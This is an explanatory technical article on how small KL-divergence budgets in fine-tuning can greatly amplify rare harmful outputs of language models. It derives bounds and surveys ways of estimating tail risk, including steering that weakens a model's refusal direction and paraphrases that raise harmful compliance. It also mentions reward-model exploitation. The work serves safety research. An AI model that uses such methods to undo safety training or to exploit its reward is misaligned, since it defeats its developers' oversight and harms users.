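# How much a small divergence budget can amplify rare harmful behaviors of a pretrained model

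## What a divergence budget is and why rare behaviors matter

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Fine-tuning is further training that shifts those probabilities so that the model, for example, follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or refuses dangerous requests. Developers often limit how much the fine-tuned model may differ from the model it started from, called the reference model. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of how much the two models' probabilities differ. The divergence budget is the largest KL divergence they allow. A small budget keeps the two models similar on average, but some behaviors are so rare in the reference model that they barely affect an average. For example, the reference model might give working instructions for a weapon once in a million outputs. The highest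 probability such a behavior can reach within a small budget can be calculated exactly, and it depends only weakly on how rare the behavior was to begin with.

### Probabilities of whole outputs

A model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. Multiplying these gives the probability of the complete output. In the notation of Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, with x for the prompt and y for an output of T tokens:

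π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Such products shrink fast. If each token of a 100-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Almost any particular long output is improbable, even if it is harmless, so it is more useful to measure the probability of a set of outputs, such as all the completions that a given grader would mark as harmful. A rare harmful behavior is a set of this kind whose total probability under the reference model, called the starting probability q, is very small. The set's total probability under the fine-tuned model is the final probability p, and the amplification factor is p divided by q.

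Pretraining sets the model's initial probabilities. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token as probable as possible across an enormous body of text. Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that this objective favors imitation of internet text, which contains insults, falsehoods and people's private details. Supervised fine-tuning, the second stage in the sequence that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes, then applies much the same objective to a curated set of instructions and responses. Responses like those in the set become more probable and, since probabilities sum to one, others become less probable.

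Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs rather than on example answers. A reward function scores the outputs, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons of responses. In RL with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. Safety training can use supervised examples, RL or both to move probability from harmful completions to refusals. The probability of harmful completions stays above zero because the standard output layer gives every token a positive probability.

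### KL divergence, worked in nats

The KL divergence between two models is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Take a toy reference model with only two possible replies to a prompt, a harmful one with probability 0.01 and a harmless one with probability 0.99. Fine-tuning changes these to 0.10 and 0.90. The log ratio is ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.303 for the harmful reply and ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095 for the harmless one. Averaged over the fine-tuned model's own replies:

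KL(fine-tuned || reference) = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats

One could just as well average over the reference model's replies, with the ratio turned upside down:

KL(reference || fine-tuned) = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) = −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071 nats

The two directions differ by a factor of two here, and the ratio between them can be arbitrarily large. A fine-tuned model that never gave the harmful reply would be 0.010 nats from the reference in the first direction and infinitely far from it in the second. The RL literature calls the first direction reverse KL and the second forward KL. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, bases the names on where the samples come from: an RL penalty averages over the model's own outputs and is a reverse KL, while supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL from the training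 data to the model. This forward KL measures distance to the data and does not involve the reference model. From here on, "KL divergence" alone means KL(fine-tuned || reference).

A real model has too many possible outputs to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling outputs from the fine-tuned model, computing the log probability of each under the fine-tuned and pretrained models, and averaging the difference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows how this estimate splits into a sum of per-token terms. A few thousand samples give a decent picture of ordinary outputs, but they will usually contain no instance of a behavior that still occurs in one in a million outputs after training.

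### Hard caps and penalties

A developer can impose the limit as a hard cap, looking for the highest expected reward among models whose KL divergence from the reference is at most B nats. Far more common in language model training is a penalty:

maximize: expected reward − β × KL(fine-tuned || reference)

The coefficient β (beta) sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that lowering β weakens the penalty on drift and leaves room for more aggressive pursuit of reward.

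A penalty with coefficient β sets a ceiling on divergence, though the actual amount depends on how much reward is available. The reference model has zero penalty, so if a fine-tuned model does better on the penalized objective, its penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, this limits divergence to one nat at β = 1 and ten nats at β = 0.1. Coefficients used in practice tend to be smaller still. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as typical for RL with verifiable rewards and treats β = 1 as a stress test. At 0.04 the ceiling is 25 nats if the penalty applies to the output as a whole, but often it does not. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, averages the penalty over tokens in the form that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) sets out, so the total divergence over a long answer can be many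 times higher.

Early RLHF used a limit between the two kinds. As Lambert recounts, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β during training. The controller raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at about the same divergence, which made them comparable. Later practice switched to a small fixed β or none.

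### What the limit is for

One purpose of the KL term is to keep the model's text fluent. Optimizing a reward can push a model toward text that scores well but reads badly, and Shah and colleagues describe the term as holding the search to coherent sequences. Another purpose is to guard against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities while a model learns a new one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this can happen without the term because the objective then makes no reference to the original model. There is good evidence linking divergence to forgetting. Lambert reports a study in which forward divergence, measured on the new task's data, accounted for 96% of the variance in how much models forgot.

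The penalty's third purpose is to guard against errors in the reward model, which is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. A language model that only maximizes the reward model's score may exploit these errors, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this risk as the reason for the penalty. The penalty discourages the language model from changing enough to find the errors, though how well this works depends on the flaw.

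Developers also use the penalty to keep training from stalling. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained models to write database queries. In a run without a penalty, the model's entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. A small penalty early in training slowed the fall, and accuracy kept improving for longer.

Fluency, retained skill and variety are mostly properties of typical outputs, so a limit on average divergence works well for preserving them. It is much less clear whether the limit also keeps rare outputs rare, because they have little weight in the average.

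### Current practice

In December 2025, Shah and colleagues called KL regularization ubiquitous in the RL training of language models. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as widely used, but also finds little consensus among leading open recipes on core choices such as the training objective. The published recipes support this finding better than they support the claim that KL regularization is ubiquitous.

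Several developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls removing it common practice and reports that doing so caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training. *GLM-5* (2026) reports removing it from reasoning RL to speed up improvement. According to Lambert, the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. He also reports that in his team's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

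Many of these recipes instead keep each update close to a recent version of the model. In large RL systems, one copy of the model generates outputs while another receives the updates, and the two drift apart. GLM-5's reasoning RL ignores any token whose probability under the two copies differs by more than a factor of two, and *Tmax* (2026), the terminal-agent recipe, masks tokens on a similar test. Rules like these don't limit how far the model can move from the original over many updates.

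Others keep the penalty but vary its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* found that the best strength differs by domain and that for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, can work better. ReToolSQL lowers the penalty coefficient β from 0.005 to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces its predecessor's final mixed RL stage with distillation, training the model to match more than ten specialist models by minimizing a reverse KL to each. This KL measures divergence from the teachers, so it sets no budget relative to the starting model.

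Other studies reset the reference model during training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term came to dominate the loss during prolonged training and progress slowed, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model being trained. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets did better in RLHF than a fixed or gradually falling β. Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for resetting. They construct a case in which the best response starts with a probability of at least one in six, yet plain policy-gradient training with a KL penalty to the original model drives that probability almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. This can happen despite the penalty because removing an outcome with probability one in six can require as little as 0.18 nats of divergence.

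Each reset of the reference model also renews the budget, so a cap on the divergence at each stage does not cap the final model's divergence from the original. In the toy model, raising the probability of the harmful reply from 1% to 10% used 0.144 nats. If the resulting model becomes the new reference, raising the probability from 10% to 30% uses another 0.154. The two stages use about 0.30 nats in total, but the final model is 0.78 nats from the original because KL divergences do not simply add across stages.

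Training without a KL term still produces a divergence that can be measured. Lambert shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0 in which the KL to the reference rose and then fluctuated while reward increased over about a million episodes. He adds that RL on a model's own samples tends to find solutions near the starting point even without a penalty on distance. For such a run, B is the divergence that training produced, and any bound that holds for a budget of B nats still applies.

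### Small probabilities at scale

A failure rate of one in a million still produces about one failure a day in a service that answers a million queries a day, and about a thousand a day at a billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the observation that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. The paper's method uses the results of a limited test to forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries.

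Testing after fine-tuning may not reveal a change either. If training raises the rate from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the service with a million daily queries goes from one failure a day to a hundred. A test of a thousand queries would still show no failures about nine times out of ten. These figures assume that every query is equally risky, but real queries differ in risk, and q is always defined for a particular prompt or mix of prompts.

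It is also defined relative to a particular reference model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the reference in RLHF as a frozen copy of either the supervised fine-tuned model or the raw pretrained one. This choice greatly affects how rare harmful behavior is. A raw pretrained model has not been trained to refuse and may often comply with harmful requests, in which case q is not small and there is no rare behavior to amplify. A safety-trained model rarely complies. When someone fine-tunes a released chat model, that safety-trained model is the reference, and q is the rate of harmful behavior that remains after its safety training. If fine-tuning brings back behavior that safety training had suppressed, the model moves away from its reference, though it may be moving closer to the raw pretrained model.

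Suppose a fixed reference model produces the harmful behavior with probability q, and the fine-tuned model may diverge from it by at most B nats. How large can p, the fine-tuned model's probability of that behavior, become?

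## The largest amplification a given budget allows

With a budget of 0.1 nats, a behavior that starts at one in a million can rise to at most about 1.2% of the fine-tuned model's outputs. If it starts at one in a billion, the limit is still about 0.7%. Both figures come from one inequality with a short proof.

### Merging the outputs into two groups

Take one prompt and sort every possible output into two groups, harmful and harmless. The harmful group has total probability q under the reference model and p under the fine-tuned model. Each harmful output also has a share of its group, meaning its own probability divided by the group's total. Its probability is then p times its share in the fine-tuned model and q times its share in the reference model, so its log ratio splits into two parts:

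ln(p/q) + ln(share in the fine-tuned model / share in the reference model)

Harmless outputs split the same way, with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q. Averaging over the fine-tuned model's outputs gives

KL(fine-tuned || reference) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + p × D₁ + (1 − p) × D₀

Here D₁ is the KL divergence between the two models' shares within the harmful group, and D₀ is the same quantity for the harmless group. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last two terms cannot raise the total. If the total is at most B, then

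B ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side is the two-outcome divergence, which is the KL divergence left after merging all outputs into two outcomes, harmful and not harmful. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) uses the same merging step to bound how much a learner's dependence on its training data can amplify a rare event.

A fine-tuned model reaches the minimum if it leaves the shares unchanged. It then multiplies the probability of every harmful output by p/q and that of every harmless output by (1 − p)/(1 − q), so D₁ and D₀ are zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof that any other model with the same p has a larger divergence from the reference. The excess is exactly that model's divergence from the uniformly rescaled model.

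For q of one in a million and B = 0.1, the two factors are about 11,900 and 0.988. An amplification of 11,900 fits within this budget because it enters the average as a logarithm, 9.4, and only 1.2% of the fine-tuned model's outputs are amplified this much. The other 98.8% are slightly less probable than before.

Amplifying some harmful outputs more than others uses more of the divergence budget for the same total probability of harm. Suppose the fine-tuned model's harmful outputs are all the same one, which made up a millionth of the harmful group in the reference model. Then D₁ is 13.8 nats, and the highest probability of harm that a budget of 0.1 nats allows falls from 1.2% to about 0.5%.

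### The largest final probability

The two-outcome divergence increases as p rises above q, so the largest permitted p is the point where the divergence equals B. That point has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by trial and error in a few steps. For example, at q = 0.000001 and p = 0.0119, the first term is 0.112 and the second is −0.012, which add up to 0.100.

| Starting probability q | Largest p, B = 0.01 nats | Largest p, B = 0.1 nats | Largest p, B = 1 nat | Cost of certainty (p = 1) |
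|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0038 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 9.2 nats |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00079 | 0.0068 | 0.059 | 20.7 nats |

The largest p depends much more on the budget than on how rare the behavior is. Increasing the budget tenfold raises it by a factor of six to nine. At B = 0.1, making the behavior a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the largest p by less than half.

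The amplification factor depends strongly on q, although the final probability depends on it weakly. At B = 0.1, the factor is about 230 in the first row, 11,900 in the second and 6.8 million in the third. The rarer the behavior, the more a fixed budget can multiply its probability, which nearly cancels the protection that rarity seems to offer.

Setting p = 1 reduces the divergence to ln(1/q), which gives the last column. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* derives the same value for the divergence of the "filtered model", the reference model conditioned on the behavior occurring. If the behavior is a thousand times rarer in the reference model, making it certain takes another 6.9 nats.

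Raising a rare behavior's probability to one half takes a smaller budget than making it certain. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the two-outcome divergence to find the smallest budget that can reverse a model's choice between two options, by pushing the favored option below one half. That takes 0.51 nats if the model starts out choosing its favorite 90% of the time and 6.2 nats if it does so 99.9999% of the time. The paper plots the required budget against the favorite's starting probability, and the curve rises steeply near 1. If the budget is plotted against the rarity of the other option on a logarithmic scale, the curve is close to a straight line that climbs 1.15 nats each time that option becomes ten times rarer.

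### Budgets below and above the starting probability

While p stays small, the bound simplifies. Writing a for the amplification factor p/q,

B/q ≈ a ln a − a + 1

so the largest amplification depends only on the ratio of the budget to the starting probability. A budget equal to q allows an amplification of e, about 2.7. For a one-in-a-million behavior that is a millionth of a nat. Removing the behavior completely costs about the same, since setting p = 0 gives −ln(1 − q), which is very nearly q. A budget large enough for safety training to eliminate a rare behavior is therefore also large enough for some other training run to nearly triple it.

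When B is far below q, the largest p is close to

p ≈ q + √(2Bq)

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives the steps behind this formula. It treats a misaligned event as a set of outputs and calculates how far a small budget can reduce the event's probability. For small changes, that probability shifts by the covariance between the changes in log probability and an indicator that is 1 for outputs in the set and 0 otherwise. The KL divergence is about half the mean square of the changes in log probability, so a budget of B allows changes of typical size √(2B). The indicator's standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), or nearly √q when q is small. The largest possible shift is the product of this standard deviation and √(2B), or about √(2Bq), and to this order it is the same for increases and decreases.

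In this range, rarer behaviors can still gain less probability. With a budget of 0.00000001 nats, the probability of a one-in-10,000 behavior can rise by about 0.0000014, and that of a one-in-a-million behavior by a tenth as much. But budgets this small are of little practical use. Even keeping a one-in-a-million behavior from more than doubling in probability requires a cap of about 0.0000004 nats per output, and the smallest budget in the table is some 26,000 times larger than that.

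Real budgets are far above q, and there the bound becomes

p ≈ B / (ln(p/q) − 1), or roughly B / ln(p/q)

With q at one in a million and B = 0.1 nats, the rough version gives p ≈ 0.0107, and the version with the −1 gives 0.0119, which matches the exact value to three significant figures. Because q appears only inside a logarithm, lowering it from one in a million to one in a billion raises ln(p/q) from 9.4 to 15.7 and reduces p by less than half. At this budget, q would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁷ for rarity alone to keep p below one in a thousand.

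Individual strings of text can have probabilities that small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the same approximation, a divergence of about p ln(p/q), to a string that an automated search had found to score well with a reward model. The Llama 2 chat model gave this string a log probability of −1,339.7, or about 10⁻⁵⁸². A model that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 would be 13.35 nats from the original, and its average reward would be only 0.026 higher. The same 13.35 nats could raise the probability of a behavior from one in a million to about 97%. Harm rarely depends on one exact string, so the relevant q is the total probability of all outputs that would do the damage, which is usually far larger than the probability of any one of them. Even this string could appear about once in 13,000 outputs with a divergence of 0.1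 nats.

### Why Pinsker's inequality is too loose here

The standard textbook way to turn a KL divergence into a statement about probabilities is Pinsker's inequality:

|p − q| ≤ √(B/2)

Pinsker's inequality, p − q ≤ √(B/2), holds for every event at once and does not require knowing q, the event's probability under the pretrained model. With B = 0.1, it allows the probability p of a one-in-a-million behavior to rise to 22%, when the true maximum is 1.2%. With B = 0.01, the two figures are 7% and 0.16%, so the relative overstatement grows as the budget shrinks.

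Pinsker's inequality is close to exact for events that start near even odds. If q is 0.5 and B is 0.1, it limits p to 0.724, and the exact limit is 0.720. It suits quantities that depend on typical outputs. *ARES* (2025), a method for training models to match their reasoning effort to a problem's difficulty, uses a bound of this type to argue that a KL budget limits the change in average reasoning length. The inequality is much looser for rare events. If q is one in a million and B is 0.1, its limit on p is 19 times the exact limit, though the exact limit still allows the behavior to become 11,900 times as common.

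### The same limit as a penalty

Now replace the cap with a penalty of β per nat, and suppose the reward is 1 for the behavior and 0 for everything else. A model that spends its divergence efficiently then scores p minus β times the two-outcome divergence. Raising p a little adds reward at a rate of 1 and adds penalty at a rate of β times the logarithm of the odds ratio, where the odds are p/(1 − p) after training and q/(1 − q) before. The best model is the one at which the two rates are equal:

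p/(1 − p) = exp(1/β) × q/(1 − q)

The penalty thus multiplies the odds of the behavior by exp(1/β), whatever the original odds. This is a special case of a general rule that Dymetman derives, in which the optimum multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

For q at one in a million, β = 1 gives a final probability p of 0.0000027. At β = 0.1 the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000 and p is 0.022. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million and p is 0.998. This halving of β raises the behavior from 2% of outputs to nearly all of them, and the divergence from 0.19 nats to 13.8. The jump is abrupt because making the behavior certain always takes 13.8 nats here, which adds a penalty of 13.8β, while the reward can never exceed 1. The reward for near-certainty outweighs the penalty only when β is below about 0.072.

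This makes β a poor safety setting, because nobody can tell from its value where the jump lies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes a related problem with ordinary tasks, where reaching a 90% success rate takes β = 0.45 if the reference model succeeds half the time and β = 0.23 if it succeeds a tenth of the time. Applying the same formula to a reference model that succeeds once in a million tries gives β = 0.062, so making success 100,000 times rarer lowers the required β from 0.23 by less than a factor of four. With β = 0.04, the figure given earlier as typical for RL with verifiable rewards, a penalty on the whole output would let a rewarded behavior rise from a probability of one in a billion to 98.6%.

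Real rewards also favor other outputs, which leaves less probability for the behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the multiplier on the behavior's odds as the reference model's average of exp(reward/β) over outputs that show the behavior, divided by the same average over outputs that do not. Rare, high-scoring alternatives can dominate the second average, so weakening the regularization (lowering β) amplifies a harmful behavior only if little else scores higher. Suppose the behavior always gets a reward of 1, while one in a thousand of the other outputs gets 2 and the rest get 0. At β = 1, the odds of the behavior rise by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.1, they fall to about a twentieth of their starting value because most of the probability moves to the higher-scoring outputs.

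Two common changes to the objective raise the multiplier above exp(1/β). The first rewards success in at least one of k attempts, so that the model keeps a variety of approaches. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimum for this objective, in which the exponent 1/β becomes k(1 − p)^(k−1)/β. This exponent is nearly k/β for a rare behavior and shrinks as the behavior's probability p grows. With β = 1 and k = 16, a behavior that starts at one in a million ends up at about 3%, compared with 0.00027% when the objective rewards a single attempt.

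The other change is part of GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If the success rate is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the gap between the rewards for success and failure becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)). That gap is never below 2, and it is 1,000 when p is one in a million, although implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which reduces the gap. In the idealized algorithm, each round therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by roughly exp(2/β) or more. At β = 0.1, that raises the behavior's probability from one in a million to at least 99.8%. The analysis assumes that each round finds the exact optimum and uses the true success rate, which real training estimates from a small group of samples.

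### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The kept outputs follow a new distribution that diverges from the reference, even though the method involves no training. Suppose the score has no ties and ranks every harmful output above every harmless one. The method returns a harmful output whenever at least one of the n draws is harmful, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 1,000 and q at one in a million, this is about 0.001.

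The divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats. Many papers treated this expression as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. They also showed that if there are no ties and no output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Any one long output is usually so improbable that this error is negligible.

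Best-of-n is very inefficient here, using 5.9 nats to raise the probability of harmful outputs to one in a thousand. Rescaling all harmful outputs by one factor and all other outputs by another would reach the same probability with 0.0059 nats, a thousandth as much, and could reach 48% with the full 5.9 nats. Best-of-n uses more because it shifts probability according to the whole ranking. Keeping the best of 1,000 draws moves nearly all the probability into roughly the top thousandth of outputs, and harmful outputs make up only a thousandth of that.

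Ties in the score can greatly reduce the divergence. If harmful outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, and the method breaks ties at random, the relative probabilities within each group don't change, and the divergence drops to 0.0059 nats with the same final probability of harmful output. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outputs, one of them preferred, in which the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the usual expression grows without limit as n increases.

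*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-n with the optimum of the KL-penalized objective for the same reward. If the penalized optimum has a divergence of at least ln n − (n − 1)/n, its average reward is at least as high as that of best-of-n. Best-of-n has a safety advantage because it multiplies no output's probability by more than n, while a KL budget alone does not guarantee such a limit.

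### Why training may fall short of the maximum

The bound is an upper limit, and a fine-tuned model can be many nats from its reference without producing the behavior any more often. Safety training moves a model away from its reference to make harmful outputs rarer. Most other fine-tuning is unrelated to the behavior, and the divergence it uses on style, format or skill is no longer available for amplification. But even a small remaining budget allows large amplification. If changes among harmless outputs use nine-tenths of a one-nat budget, the remaining 0.1 nats still allow a one-in-a-million behavior to reach about 1.2%.

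RL also has to sample a behavior before it can reinforce it. With 16 samples per prompt, a one-in-a-million behavior appears in about one group in 62,500, and its reward has no effect in the others. The behavior may have a probability of 99.8% at the optimum for β = 0.05, but a training run that never samples it gets no direct signal to move toward that optimum.

The network may be unable to represent the uniformly rescaled model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a three-token vocabulary, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The trained model conditions each token only on the previous one, so it cannot directly compare the last token with the first. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. At β = 0.1 the trained model passed almost always, but it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine passing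 sequences. A model with full access to the earlier tokens could represent the ideal solution, yet gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed this way when β was small enough. In the derivation above, such a model has a large D₁ and uses more divergence than the minimum needed to reach its final pass probability.

Lee and colleagues' small-change formula includes a similar restriction. If training can adjust log probabilities only in certain directions, the behavior's probability changes only to the extent that those directions correlate with the behavior. How close real training comes to the ceiling depends on the reward and the data, and has to be measured.

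The inequality also gives the minimum divergence implied by an observed amplification, regardless of how the model was fine-tuned. If a behavior has gone from one in a million outputs to half of all outputs on some prompt, the fine-tuned model is at least 6.2 nats from its reference on that prompt.

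## How probable rare harmful outputs are before fine-tuning

A safety-trained model that refuses a harmful request once will often comply if someone samples thousands of answers. Researchers can measure a harmful output's starting probability down to about one in 10,000 with a practical number of samples. For rarer outputs, they rely on indirect estimates, some as low as one in 200 billion for a single request.

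### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, without jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one greedy output, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, and sampled 10,000 outputs from the model's own probabilities. A grading model scored every output from 0 to 1, and they counted outputs scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

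| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If the starting probability q is one in 10,000, 10,000 samples will include at least one harmful output 63% of the time. The last column is therefore a rough count of the requests with q above one in 10,000. A request with no harmful outputs in 10,000 samples may still have a q of up to about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence, so the table does not show that Olmo 3 is safe on the other 82% of requests.

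Grader errors matter a great deal at this scale. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a hit on 63% of requests even if the model never complied. Olmo 3's low figure implies that the false-alarm rate on its answers can't be much above two in 100,000, if that rate is the same for every request. The grader may make more mistakes on other models' answers, though, and Angell and colleagues list grader error among their method's limitations.

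The probabilities also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.00000013 with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst paraphrase. To produce the same increase without changing the prompt, fine-tuning would have to make the model diverge from the original by at least 3.8 nats on that prompt.

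The worst paraphrase is the one with the highest of 25 estimates, so some of that jump could be estimation error. Direct sampling on a subset of 100 requests suggests that most of it is real. With 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst paraphrases. A q measured on one wording of a request is therefore a poor guide to q for another user's wording.

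### Importance sampling

A one-in-a-million output appears about once in a million samples, and estimating its probability to within about 10% takes a hundred million. Importance sampling reduces the cost by sampling from a different model, the proposal, in which the behavior is common, and then correcting for the difference:

estimated q = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × π(yᵢ)/r(yᵢ)

The sum runs over k outputs sampled from the proposal. The indicator h(y) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, π(y) is the output's probability under the reference model, and r(y) is its probability under the proposal. The ratio π(y)/r(y) is the output's weight. Each harmful output is sampled with probability r(y) and is weighted by π(y)/r(y), so it contributes π(y) on average. These contributions add up to q if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the reference model can.

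The ideal proposal raises the probability of every harmful output by the same factor. Suppose q is one in a million and the proposal gives a harmful output half the time. Every harmful sample then has a weight of 0.000002, and the only uncertainty is how many samples are harmful. A hundred samples give a relative standard error of 10%, while plain sampling would need about 100 million to do the same. Raising all harmful outputs by the same factor is also how a fine-tuned model reaches a given probability of harmful output with the least divergence.

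Angell and colleagues approximated the ideal proposal by steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. They weakened the activation direction associated with refusal. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could also blend the two models' token probabilities or return control to the original after the first few tokens. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

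The comparison cannot validate much smaller estimates, because 10,000 plain samples usually contain no outputs much rarer than one in 10,000. For example, Angell and colleagues estimate a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² that Phi-4 answers a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Plain sampling would take about 200 billion outputs to produce one such answer.

### Why uneven amplification ruins an estimate

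Suppose there are two kinds of harmful output, A and B, each with a probability of 0.0000005 under the reference model, so their total probability q is one in a million. The proposal raises the probability of A to 50% and leaves B unchanged. A sample of 1,000 outputs will contain about 500 of kind A, each with a weight of 0.000001, and almost certainly none of kind B. The estimate will therefore be about 0.0000005, half the true value.

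About one run in 2,000 includes an output of kind B, with a weight of 1, and its estimate is about 0.001, a thousand times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but the estimate from almost every run is too low. A typical run shows no sign of this error, because half the samples are harmful and their weights are all equal. If A had made up only 1% of the harmful probability, the usual estimate would have been a hundred times too low and looked just as stable.

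Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance that separates the two sources of error:

variance = (q²/k) × [(1 − s)/s + χ²/s]

Here s is the proposal's probability of the behavior, and χ² is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much the two models differ in the relative probabilities of different harmful outputs. It is zero if the proposal amplifies every harmful output by the same factor. In the example it is about 250,000, which makes the bracket about 500,000, compared with a million for plain sampling. The proposal is therefore only twice as efficient as plain sampling, although it produces harmful outputs 500,000 times as often.

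Amplifying outputs evenly is hard in a language model because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens. If the reference model makes each token only 10% more likely than the proposal does, a 50-token output has a weight of about 117.

### Estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues' own method fine-tunes a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. Training maximizes a search signal minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The signal must increase as the model gets closer to the behavior, even in samples where the behavior does not occur. When the target is a particular token, for example, the signal is the average log probability of that token at each position. Training strengthens the penalty if the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it if they are more even than necessary.

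The main tests estimated how often GPT-2 Small or the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would produce a given token somewhere in a short continuation. Adding up the token's probability at each step of ordinary samples, until it first appears, gives an accurate reference value even if the token almost never appears. The researchers could therefore check estimates down to one in a billion.

For ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. The method was still more than 800 times as efficient on average when training the proposal was included.

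The gains were much smaller for combinations of tokens. At best, the method was 35 times as efficient as plain sampling when three tokens had to appear in order, and 11 times as efficient when they could appear in any order. For the most common combinations, training the proposal took more computation than it saved. The only test involving harmful content used a simple profanity classifier. Harmful advice can take many forms, and a search signal that favors only some of them would produce the uneven amplification described above.

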